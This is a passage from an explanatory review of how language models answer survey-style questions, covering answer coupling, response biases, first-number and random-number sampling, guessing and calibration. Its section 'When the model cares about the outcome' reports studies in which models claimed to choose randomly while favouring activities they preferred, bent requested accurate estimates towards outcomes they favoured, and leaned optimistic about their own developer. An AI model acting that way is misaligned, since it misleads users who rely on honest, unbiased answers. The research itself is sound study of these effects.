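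Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of an earlier answer on a later one in 22 open-weight models. The study used 120 topics, with six yes-or-no questions on each. For chess, these included "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong put one question in the conversation, wrote in the model's answer as either "Yes" or "No", and then asked a second question on the same topic. The two versions differed only in that one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from it.

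Armstrong measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The effect of the first answer on the second, which the study calls *coupling*, is

$$\kappa = \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid \text{first answer yes})}{P(\text{no}\mid \text{first answer yes})} - \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid \text{first answer no})}{P(\text{no}\mid \text{first answer no})}$$

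If the model answers "yes" to the second question with probability 0.8 when the first answer is "Yes" and 0.6 when it is "No", the coupling is $\log 4 - \log 1.5 \approx 0.98$. The second answer shifts towards the first when the coupling is positive and away from it when the coupling is negative.

Changing the first answer shifted the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in every model except Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, where the average was 71 points. For most pairs of questions, a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but more likely in the three models without instruction tuning.

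The task instruction could also reverse the direction of the coupling. Most of the tests told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. With that prompt, 12% of the question pairs had positive coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. When the prompt described a helpful assistant instead, 81% did. The questions and inserted answers were the same, so a researcher who tested only one prompt could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether this model tends to agree with itself.

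Some coupling between answers is reasonable. If an unknown adult has just said that chess is a sport, a good simulation should treat that as evidence of what this person thinks a sport is. Armstrong's measure doesn't distinguish such inferences from a habit of repeating or alternating answers.

For each question, Armstrong compared the model's internal state just after a "Yes" with its state just after a "No", and found a pattern of differences that was largely shared across topics. Removing this shared pattern from the model's computation left at most 17% of the coupling, while removing a random pattern usually left nearly all of it. Under Zaller and Feldman's account, the pattern should vary more by topic, because a question about Russia brings different ideas to mind than a question about chess. A pattern shared across unrelated topics looks more like a general leaning towards "yes" or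 "no". In a few of the models, removing it also changed many answers to questions asked on their own, which fits this interpretation.

The effect may therefore arise partly at the response stage, and the experiment can't show how much of the rest comes from retrieval and how much from judgement. Topic matters to some extent, since Armstrong could partly predict the coupling between two questions from how similar their individual patterns were. Armstrong also wrote the first answers rather than letting the models produce them, and turned thinking off in the models where it was optional. An answer that a model had reached by reasoning might influence later answers differently.

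Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents have also found order effects. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) repeated an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing and found that the order of questions about near and distant housing shifted the results of four models. It found no clear shift in people, but it didn't compare the models with people directly. A clear effect in only one group doesn't by itself show that the groups differ.

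### Response: choosing among the options

The forbid/allow effect seems to arise at the last stage, when people turn an attitude into an answer. According to *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, people with similar attitudes answer differently depending on the verb, and they are more willing to say "no, not forbid" than "yes, allow". If so, the wording changed the answer without changing the opinion behind it.

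Early research looked for these effects in language models. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja and colleagues took some of their questions from Schuman and Presser's work, according to Effortmark's *Book review* of the 1981 book. The models they tested mostly did not change their answers as people do. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favoured certain positions and labels, such as the option marked "A", and that their answers were nearly random when the researchers shuffled the options. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues found that models took different political positions when they had to pick an option than when they could write freely.

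Some newer models are less sensitive to the order of the options. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order and label effects in the models it tested, but changing the order of the answers shifted GPT-5-mini's yes-or-no results by as much as 23 points. Small models can still be very sensitive. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average response of models built on Phi-3-mini by about a fifth of the scale's length. The same study describes such effects in human surveys as generally modest.

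Shuffling the options doesn't remove every bias, because a model may prefer high numbers or agreement wherever they appear. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested for this with reversed items, a standard precaution in personality testing. A questionnaire on neuroticism includes items such as "I worry about things", where agreement indicates more of the trait, and reversed items such as "I keep my cool", where agreement indicates less. More neurotic people tend to agree more with the first kind and less with the second, whereas a preference for one end of the scale shifts the answers to both in the same direction.

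On a scale from 1 to 5, let $F$ be a respondent's average answer to the ordinary items and $R$ the average answer to the reversed ones. Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait $\theta$ and the response bias $b$ as

$$\theta = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3$$

A model that answers 4 to every item has a trait score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of 1. A researcher who used only the ordinary items would score it 4 for neuroticism and call it anxious, while one who used only the reversed items would flip the scale, score it 2, and call it calm.

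Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models' answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with the ordinary neuroticism items agreed less with the reversed ones (correlation −0.82), but models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other (+0.68). If $\rho$ is this correlation, bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic differences between respondents, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the questionnaire's five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16% for people and from 81 to 90% for models. Five models gave the same number for every item.

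Meyer and colleagues tested whether the method of asking had produced this result by varying three parts of it. The model saw each item either alone or after the preceding items. The researchers took its answer either from text it wrote, restricted to the permitted options, or from the probabilities it gave to each option. The scale ran either in its normal direction or in reverse. Two extra versions used real people's earlier answers as context, making ten conditions in total. In every condition, a model's answers seemed less consistent on measures with more reversed items. The correlations, across up to 29 personality and risk-taking measures, were between −0.83 and −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. Changing the context, extraction method or option order therefore doesn't remove the problem.

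The 81 to 90% figure describes differences *between* models. If training had given all 56 much the same personality, their traits would differ little, and even a modest bias would account for most of the remaining differences. But the models were also more biased than people in absolute terms. Averaged over 14 of the measures, the bias was 0.48 in open-weight models, 0.23 in the ten proprietary ones (which included Claude and GPT-5.4 models), and 0.09 for the average person. This comparison makes people look somewhat less biased than they are, because averaging thousands of them cancels out individual quirks. Compared with individual people, the proprietary models were no more biased than the median person on two of the five personality traits and about twice as biased on two others.

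The cause is still unknown. A general tendency to agree with the user would push all the models the same way, but some leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end.

The 2024 studies mostly tested whether models show the same biases as people. Newer studies show that a model can have strong biases of its own, which differ between models and sometimes between system prompts. A wording effect found in people is therefore a poor guide to how a given model will respond. Röttger and colleagues' point about forced choices still applies, because Nguyen and Salim, Armstrong, and Meyer and colleagues all limited their models to a few fixed answers, and their findings may not hold when a model can explain itself.

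### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People who get tired towards the end of a long questionnaire may choose the first acceptable option or agree with everything. Models don't get tired, and when each question starts a new conversation, its position in the questionnaire has no effect. If a model receives the whole questionnaire at once, position can still matter because the earlier text can affect later answers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had a model answer a media survey as simulated Koreans. Putting the items in random order reduced the average error from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, but the model still overestimated and underestimated the same activities.

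The same pattern can also have different causes in people and in models. People who hear a list of options often favour the last one, and Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues trace part of this to where interviewers pause when they read the question aloud. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites an earlier test of 18 models in which almost all also favoured later options. Nobody read the options aloud to the models, so pauses can't explain their preference.

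Survey researchers give each version of a question to a different half of their sample, because a person who has answered one version will remember it when answering the other. They then have to assume that the two halves hold similar opinions. With a language model, they don't need this assumption, because the same model can answer both versions in separate conversations, with no memory of the first.

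People and models differ most in why their answers vary. In Zaller and Feldman's account, people change their answers because different considerations come to mind. If a model answers immediately, two runs of the same prompt differ only in the random draw of tokens, which may produce hardly any variation. Kang asked a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, pairs of yes-or-no questions and read the answer probabilities directly. For 17 of 18 pairs, the probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that the answers were nearly fixed. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent gave the same result for 7 of 8 pairs. A thousand replies from such a model would be nearly all the same, so they can't stand in for a survey of a thousand people.

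Giving models descriptions of different people makes their answers more varied, but doesn't restore the variation that such descriptions leave unexplained in people. For *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each of 14,000 European Social Survey participants, based on a description of that person. The descriptions explained about 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. On the same scale, they accounted for 62% with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini. The other 81% in people comes from everything the description leaves out, including whatever happened to be on their minds. Running the models again with the same description added variation equal to only 12% of that remainder.

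A model that thinks before it answers fits the account of human answers more closely, at least on the surface. An early random draw of tokens can lead the thinking text towards schools in one run and wasteful spending in another, and the final answer then depends on that text. The difference between runs still starts with the random draw, though. A person's answers can also change because of what has happened since the last interview, such as a news story or a conversation with a neighbour, while a model given the same prompt in a new conversation has had no such experiences.

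## What happens when a model is asked for the first thing that comes to mind?

Psychologists sometimes ask people for the first thing that comes to mind, hoping to learn something that a direct question misses. In *The Information That Amnesic Patients Do Not Forget* (1984), Graf, Squire and Mandler had patients with amnesia and people with normal memory study lists of words. Both groups later saw the first three letters of each word, such as "mar" for "market". When asked to use the letters to recall the studied words, the patients did much worse than the others. When asked to complete the letters with the first word that came to mind, the patients produced the studied words about as often as the others did, and more often than by chance.

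The patients had therefore retained something from the list that they didn't produce when asked to recall it. This doesn't mean they believed that a word was on the list. A patient who writes "market" isn't being asked to recall the list, and may not remember seeing one. Asking for the first word that comes to mind also doesn't guarantee a spontaneous answer, because people with good memories can recognise a studied word and write it on purpose. A later method, process dissociation, tries to solve this problem.

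### First numbers in people

When people give the first number that comes to mind, they seem to mix what they think is usual with what they think is good. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2020), in *What Comes to Mind?*, asked people about everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. The mean answers were 3.38 hours for the average, 1.63 for the ideal and 2.87 for the first number that came to mind. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the results for 39 quantities. The first number lies between the average and the ideal for 25 of them, and goes past the ideal for another three.

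Bear and colleagues also invented an activity, "flubbing", that nobody could already know about. They showed 1,200 people 100 amounts of it, in minutes, each with a health grade. Depending on the condition, the best grades went to high amounts, low amounts or amounts near 50 minutes. The first number that came to people's minds differed from their own estimate of the average when high or low amounts earned the best grades, but not when amounts near 50 minutes did.

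The formula that best fitted these answers multiplies how common an amount $x$ is, $f(x)$, by a factor that grows with its value, $v(x)$:

$$P(x) = \frac{f(x)\,e^{v(x)}}{\sum_{x'} f(x')\,e^{v(x')}}$$

Suppose 30% of people watch two hours of television and 70% watch four, so the average is 3.4. If two hours has a value of 1 and four hours a value of 0, then two hours comes to mind with a probability of 0.54 instead of 0.30, and the first number that comes to mind is 2.9 on average. The inputs are invented, but the result is close to what people said.

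### GPT-4's first numbers

Sivaprasad and colleagues asked language models similar questions and concluded that models lean towards the ideal too. If a model gives an average $A$, an ideal $I$ and a sampled number $S$, their measure of the lean is

$$\alpha = (A - S)\times \operatorname{sign}(A - I)$$

This is positive whenever the sampled number is on the same side of the average as the ideal. Dividing it by $|A - I|$ puts every quantity on the same scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is the ideal. People's answers about television score 0.29.

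To compare a model directly with people, researchers asked OpenAI's long-superseded GPT-4 about 36 quantities, using the wording of the human study. Some of its mean answers look very odd next to people's.

| Quantity | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's ideal | GPT-4's first number | People's first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 | 2.87 |
| Calories a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.70 | 1,859 |
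| Hours of sleep a night | 7.40 | 7.70 | 3.20 | 7.32 |
| Minutes on social media a day | 144.10 | 30.00 | 3.05 | 59.10 |
| Cups of coffee a day | 1.85 | 2.80 | 2.52 | 2.72 |

GPT-4's answer about calories was 3.7, roughly the calories in one grape, though it had just put the ideal at 2,000. Yet on the scaled measure this answer scores 6, which is far past the ideal and counts in favour of the theory. For 25 of the 36 quantities, GPT-4's mean first number was between 2.4 and 3.8, whatever the question was about.

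### Would a fixed answer do as well?

GPT-4's first number fell on the ideal side of its average for 24 of the 36 quantities. If the ideal had no influence and each number were equally likely to fall on either side, the expected count would be about 18. But a program that gave the same answer every time would have scored 26 with any number from 2.1 to 3.3, and 30 with zero.

Fixed answers do this well because most of the quantities are things people think there should be less of, such as lies, parking tickets and time on hold. GPT-4 put the ideal below the average for 30 of the 36 quantities, so nearly any low answer falls on the same side of the average as the ideal. The informative cases are the few where the ideal is above the average.

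| Source of the first number | Ideal below average | Ideal above average | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 of 32 | 6 of 7 | 28 of 39 |
| GPT-4 | 22 of 30 | 2 of 6 | 24 of 36 |
| Always 3.3, scored against GPT-4's averages and ideals | 24 of 30 | 2 of 6 | 26 of 36 |

In the middle column, GPT-4 succeeds only on coffee and loads of laundry. It estimated both averages at about 2, so any answer near 3 would be higher. People's first numbers went up for six of the seven quantities where more is better, including sleep, exercise and reading.

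The total alone wouldn't be enough to support the human result either. Always answering 3.3 scores 25 of 39 against people's averages and ideals, close to the 28 that people scored. The human finding holds up because people's answers depend on the subject of the question and move up as well as down.

GPT-4 may have taken "the first number that comes to mind" as a request for any small number. That would mean the instruction changed the task, as in the free-association reading of the question about George III's reign. Alternatively, the replies may have been processed incorrectly. Software might have read "2,000" as 2, for example, though this wouldn't explain the figure of 3.2 hours of sleep. In either case, the table is poor evidence that answers lean towards the ideal.

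It also undermines Sivaprasad and colleagues' inference that GPT-4's values differ from ours, which they drew from finding almost no correlation (−0.02) between the size of the lean in people and in the model. Numbers that barely depend on the question would also produce a correlation near zero. Their comparison of the ideals themselves doesn't have this problem. GPT-4 gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 quantities, while people's mean ideal was zero for only one.

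### The invented hobby

Sivaprasad and colleagues also ran a version of the flubbing experiment on GPT-4, and the objection doesn't apply to this one. They told the model about a hobby called "glubbing" and listed 100 people's hours, each with a grade from A+ to D−. The hours were drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. They then asked the model to pick a sample number of hours, a hundred times in each condition, and separately asked for the average.

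| Hours with the best grades | Mean reported average | Mean number picked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Near the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

A fixed answer such as 40 can't explain the ten-hour gap between the first two rows, because it would be the same in every row. Misunderstanding the list can't explain the gap either, since the reported averages were nearly exact. The shift went in the same direction for lists with means from 145 to 545. When the numbers had random grades or none, the picks didn't differ significantly from the list.

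The effect was larger downward (8.5 hours) than upward (1.8 hours). It may also have another explanation, since someone who sees a list of graded numbers and is told to "pick a sample number" could reasonably think they should pick a good one. Sivaprasad and colleagues report that the shift persisted when prompts told the model not to lean in the graded direction, which counts against this explanation. The experiment shows that stated values can move a model's choice, but it doesn't show the effect of asking for the first number that comes to mind, because the prompt didn't ask for that.

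*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), the conference version of the study, expanded it to 500 concepts and 15 models, according to the researchers' summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025). The larger test also dropped the "first number" wording. For example, the researchers asked models for the average hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal hours, and "the number of hours". GPT-4's answer to the plain question was on the ideal side of the average it gave for 304 of the 444 concepts with a usable comparison (68%). This share ranged from 54% to 78% across models and was higher after instruction tuning in all five pairs of Llama models.

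GPT-4's replies about calories aren't evidence against this test, because the test used a different question. But the total still combines concepts whose ideals are above the average with concepts whose ideals are below it, and an answer can be low for reasons unrelated to ideals. If five people watch 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 hours of television, the mean is 3 but the median is 2. A model that took "the number of hours a person watches" to mean a typical person would answer 2, and the test would count this as a lean towards the ideal. Separate counts for ideals above and below the average, as in the table above, would help to distinguish these explanations.

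The same goes for a medical example in which GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. For 26 of them, its estimate was on the ideal side of its average. But the ideal was shorter than the average in 30 cases, so always answering slightly below the average would have put the estimate on the ideal side in all 30. Optimistic discharge dates are still a practical worry, whatever the cause.

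### Exact odds for a "random" number

Another way to avoid the objection is to study a request that has no correct answer, so that if a model keeps giving the same reply, that is itself the finding. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open-weight models for a random integer from 1 to $N$, with $N$ between 5 and 100. Earlier researchers had mostly repeated the request many times and counted the replies. Ansari instead calculated each integer's probability from the model's token probabilities, which removes sampling error.

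The probability of an answer has to include the probability that the model stops after writing it. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and starts with "1" with probability 0.60. It then stops with probability 0.05 or writes "7" with probability 0.50, and always stops after "17". Multiplying the digit probabilities alone gives 0.60 for the answer 1 and 0.30 for the answer 17. But every 17 begins with a 1, so the first figure includes the second. With the stop included, the answer 1 has a probability of $0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.03$, and 17 keeps its 0.30. In general,

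$$P(n) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

where $v$ runs over the ways of writing $n$. Ansari counted two spellings of each integer, with and without a space in front, because many models treat them as different tokens. The calculation leaves out rarer spellings. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 real replies from one small model, and the most common integer came up 58.7% of the time against a calculated 57.9%.

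Ansari then measured how far each distribution was from giving every integer an equal chance:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n) - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

Here $P(n)$ is the probability among valid answers only. The distance is 0 for an even spread and, when $N$ is 30, at most 0.967. Fifteen models had usable versions from both before and after instruction tuning, and the tuned version's answers were less evenly spread in all 15 pairs. SmolLM2-1.7B had the smallest change, from 0.145 to 0.260. In Gemma 3 4B the distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned model answered 17 with a probability of 0.9996, so it would give a different number about once in 2,500 requests.

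The tuned models avoided the same numbers but didn't favour the same one. They almost never chose 1 or $N$, which the untuned versions already chose less often than other integers. They also avoided multiples of 10, which the untuned versions chose about as often as if all numbers were equally likely. Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten pairs and lowered it in five, and Qwen3-1.7B switched from 17 to 15.

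Ansari compares this with a study in which the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across this and earlier studies, 28% of 1,770 people said 7. Kubovy and Psotka argued that people choose a number that will *look* spontaneous rather than answering spontaneously. They suggested that people avoid 0 and 1 because they are at the end of the range, 5 perhaps because it is in the middle, and the other numbers except 7 because they are even or multiples of 3. If so, the instruction to say the first thing that comes to mind works partly as a demand characteristic, a cue about the kind of answer the experimenter wants.

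Asked for a number from 1 to 10, the tuned models chose 7 most often in 28 of 33 tests. Their answers also fit the part of the account about the ends of the range. But the models mostly didn't avoid the middle, and people in this account don't avoid round numbers. The comparison is loose because the passers-by had to say the *first* number and the models had to give a *random* one, which a person could easily treat as different requests. Ansari also tested mainly one wording, on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the untuned models needed a different prompt format from the tuned ones.

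"First" is harder to define for models that think before answering. On its default setting, Qwen3-0.6B begins more than 99.9% of the time with a marker that opens its thinking and almost never with a number, so Ansari had to close the thinking section to measure anything. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, left thinking on in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and read its reasoning. To pick a random number, the model considered dice, coins, the time of day and its own non-existent birthday, sometimes going through about 40 candidates. In one case it then decided to "go with the first number that comes to mind without overthinking it". It settled on 45 after a long discussion, so 45 was not really the first number it came up with.

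### When the model cares about the outcome

Models asked to choose at random may also favour options they rate highly. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose randomly between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. In separate conversations, it asked the models to rate how much they liked each activity. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they rated higher. They still did so when they had a clock they could have used to make a truly random choice, and they mostly presented their picks as random.

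The same study gives the best evidence that values can shift numerical estimates, and its design rules out the fixed-answer explanation. Betley and colleagues asked for the single most accurate estimate of each of nine hard-to-check quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. They added a note that the user had a bet with a friend, under which an estimate above a threshold meant a donation to a good cause and any other estimate meant a donation to a bad one. A second version swapped the causes but kept the threshold, which was the model's median answer without the note.

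If $p$ is the share of estimates that led to the good donation, averaged over the two versions, the bias is

$$b = 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A model that always gives the same number produces the good donation in one version and the bad one in the other, so its $p$ is 0.5 and its bias is 0. A general tendency to guess low or to guess near the threshold also cancels out. On GPT-4's 36 quantities, the same low answers would have looked like strong values.

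The bias was about 0.8 in Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so about 90% of their estimates fell on the side that helped the good cause. In GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58% of estimates. The user had asked for accuracy, and a bet gives no information about giraffes, so this is a framing artefact by the test used for George III's reign.

The models reasoned before giving these answers. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million. The summary of its thinking shows it revising the number of spots per giraffe, which lowered the total to 48, then 41, and finally 36 million. It repeatedly wrote that it was ignoring the bet and giving an honest figure. Qwen3.6, by contrast, wrote openly that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause. Most models showed less bias when they thought longer, but that could be because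 they stop early when the first estimate favors the good cause and keep going when it doesn't.

Attributing the bias to the model's values is partly an interpretation, since the note tells the model which outcome is good and the model may be trying to please the user. Betley and colleagues tested a version in which the estimate only decided whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still leaned towards letting the user choose, though less than in the original, so a wish to please could explain some of the effect. The system prompt from Anthropic's chat service often greatly reduced the bias.

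In a more natural version without the bet, a user says they are thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. This might not be bias, because a model could take the question to be about that company's prospects in particular. Betley and colleagues therefore also showed models a tweet that doubted whether language models would lead to human-level AI and tagged a company at the end. They then asked how likely it was that *any* company would reach human-level AI through language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were still more optimistic when the tagged company was Anthropic. GPT models did not favour OpenAI on the investment question, but they may have had no preference or kept one out of their answers.

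## What changes when a model is told to guess?

In the invented replies about George III's reign, the instruction to guess only reduced how sure the model had to be before answering. With a real model, the instruction may also change which answer the model gives or how sure it appears.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is at least 0 and less than 1. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

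$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so $t$ is the confidence level above which answering is better than abstaining. If $t$ is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should abstain. If $t$ is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the same model's expected score from answering is 0.2, so it should answer. If $t$ is 0, a wrong answer loses nothing, so any answer with some chance of being right is better than abstaining.

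Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that prompts state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. (They give the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) For a threshold of 0, their suggested wording begins "Make your best guess even if you are unsure". On this reading, telling a model to guess changes the task, because it lowers the threshold.

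The same rule applies to the answers that replaced refusals. In the invented table, 60% of them were right, so switching from "recall it" to "guess" raises the score if $t$ is below 0.6 and lowers it if $t$ is higher. This calculation assumes that the instruction doesn't change any other answers.

That assumption can fail for numbers even if the model's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a model gives a 45% chance to 59 years, 35% to 60 and 20% to 63. If only the exact figure counts, it should say 59, the most probable answer. If smaller errors are better, it should say 60, which will be off by 1.05 years on average, compared with 1.15 for 59. "Best guess" doesn't specify whether the user wants the most probable answer or the one with the smallest average error.

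### Why models guess without being told to

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model confident in one wrong date would probably have repeated it, so DeepSeek-V3 seems to have been guessing despite the instruction.

Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, which includes facts, such as birthdays, that the model can't work out from any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for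 "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score on those has a reason to build a model that always answers.

The argument about scoring is based on incentives and doesn't include an experiment showing that a model guessed less after a developer changed the scoring. Developers can also reward abstention in training, regardless of how public benchmarks score it. Some have evidently found a way to reduce guessing, because guessing rates now differ greatly between models.

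The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the replies that were not right. The lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the autumn 2026 version of the test, were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. (The firm revised the questions in October, so the OpenAI and Google figures aren't strictly comparable.)

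The test's main score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but scored 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, which, together with its hallucination rate, implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini scores higher than Claude at any threshold above roughly a third.

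A high hallucination rate doesn't always mean that a model is guessing. The rate counts a wrong date the same way whether the model was confident in it or picked it at random despite being uncertain.

The wording of a test's option to abstain could matter too. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated a separate set of tests for models that choose between fixed options, partly to guard against models tuned to the tests. One test now words its "I don't know" option in ten different ways, so a model can't do well just by recognising a familiar phrase.

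### Do people hide knowledge behind "don't know"?

If a model abstains and then answers correctly when told to guess, it seems to have had information that its first response didn't show. Survey researchers have long disputed the same inference about people. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak and colleagues argued that personality affects who guesses. Of two people who know the same amount, the bolder one picks an answer and the more cautious one says "don't know". Offering a "don't know" option would then make the public look less informed than it is and distort comparisons between groups. Mondak recommended multiple-choice questions without that option, as is common in educational testing.

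Guessing raises scores even without hidden knowledge. If 40 out of 100 people say "don't know" to a question with four options, and all 40 then choose at random, about 10 of them will be right. They have to do better than that to show hidden knowledge.

In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008) asked people who had chosen "don't know" to then give their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance. Luskin and Bullock (2011) similarly concluded, from a randomised experiment with live interviews, that "don't know" means "don't know". Drawing on both studies, *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* puts the share of people who know a fact but still mark "don't know" at roughly 3%.

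Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment online. They got the same result on two survey platforms but not on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks. Workers there did answer "don't know" to questions they knew something about. Brown and Pope think the site's attention checks and other quality controls taught workers to avoid errors.

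"Don't know" answers still carry information about confidence, as the threshold rule would predict. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 survey questions asked between 1993 and 2019 and found that when more people answered "don't know" to a question, the other respondents were less confident on average. The share of "don't know" answers explained about half of the variation in average confidence across questions.

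The Mechanical Turk workers may be the best guide to language models, since penalising wrong answers in training also teaches a model to avoid errors. A model with a very low hallucination rate might be withholding some correct answers. Sturgis and colleagues' follow-up would test this directly, because it covers only questions on which the model abstained.

A correct guess is hard to interpret because an open question has no obvious chance level. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a particular person's birthday, but a random guess at the length of a long reign could easily be right. A wrong guess doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact either, since it can sometimes answer correctly when given a cue.

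### Two measures of confidence

A guessing model may also seem more or less confident in its answer depending on how researchers measure confidence. *Verbalized confidence* is the model's stated probability of being right, in words or numbers. *Token confidence* is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the answer's words.

A widely used prompt for the first kind comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The prompt asks only for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which newer models replaced long ago. They couldn't read token probabilities from most of these models, so they asked each question ten times and, in place of those probabilities, used the share of replies that gave the most common answer.

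They judged both measures by *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 with repeated sampling and 0.024 with stated probabilities. Stated probabilities usually did better.

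Asking for more guesses also reduced the error in GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions, from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. Tian and colleagues compare this with the finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

A model can have a perfect ECE even when its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. For example, a program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. So researchers also use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence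 in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four confidences would change the ECE but not the AUROC, because their order would stay the same.

### The same answer after a different instruction

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much the instruction affects token confidence when the answer doesn't change. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 combinations. Each model answered every question once, using Tian and colleagues' prompt. Kim and Kang kept that answer, its stated probability and whether it was correct. They then placed the same answer after different texts and recorded its token probabilities.

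Their measure for an answer with $m$ tokens is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$c = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_m)^{1/m}$$

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. Taking the root stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long.

The study compared three main contexts, shown in the first two rows and the last row of the table. The other rows come from an additional test that changed the prompt one part at a time. All figures are averages over the 20 combinations.

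| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question followed by "Answer:", all in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question; the model's reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Question; the reply starts with "Guess:" | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a best guess, as short as possible; "Guess:" | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability; "Guess:" | 0.663 | 0.759 |
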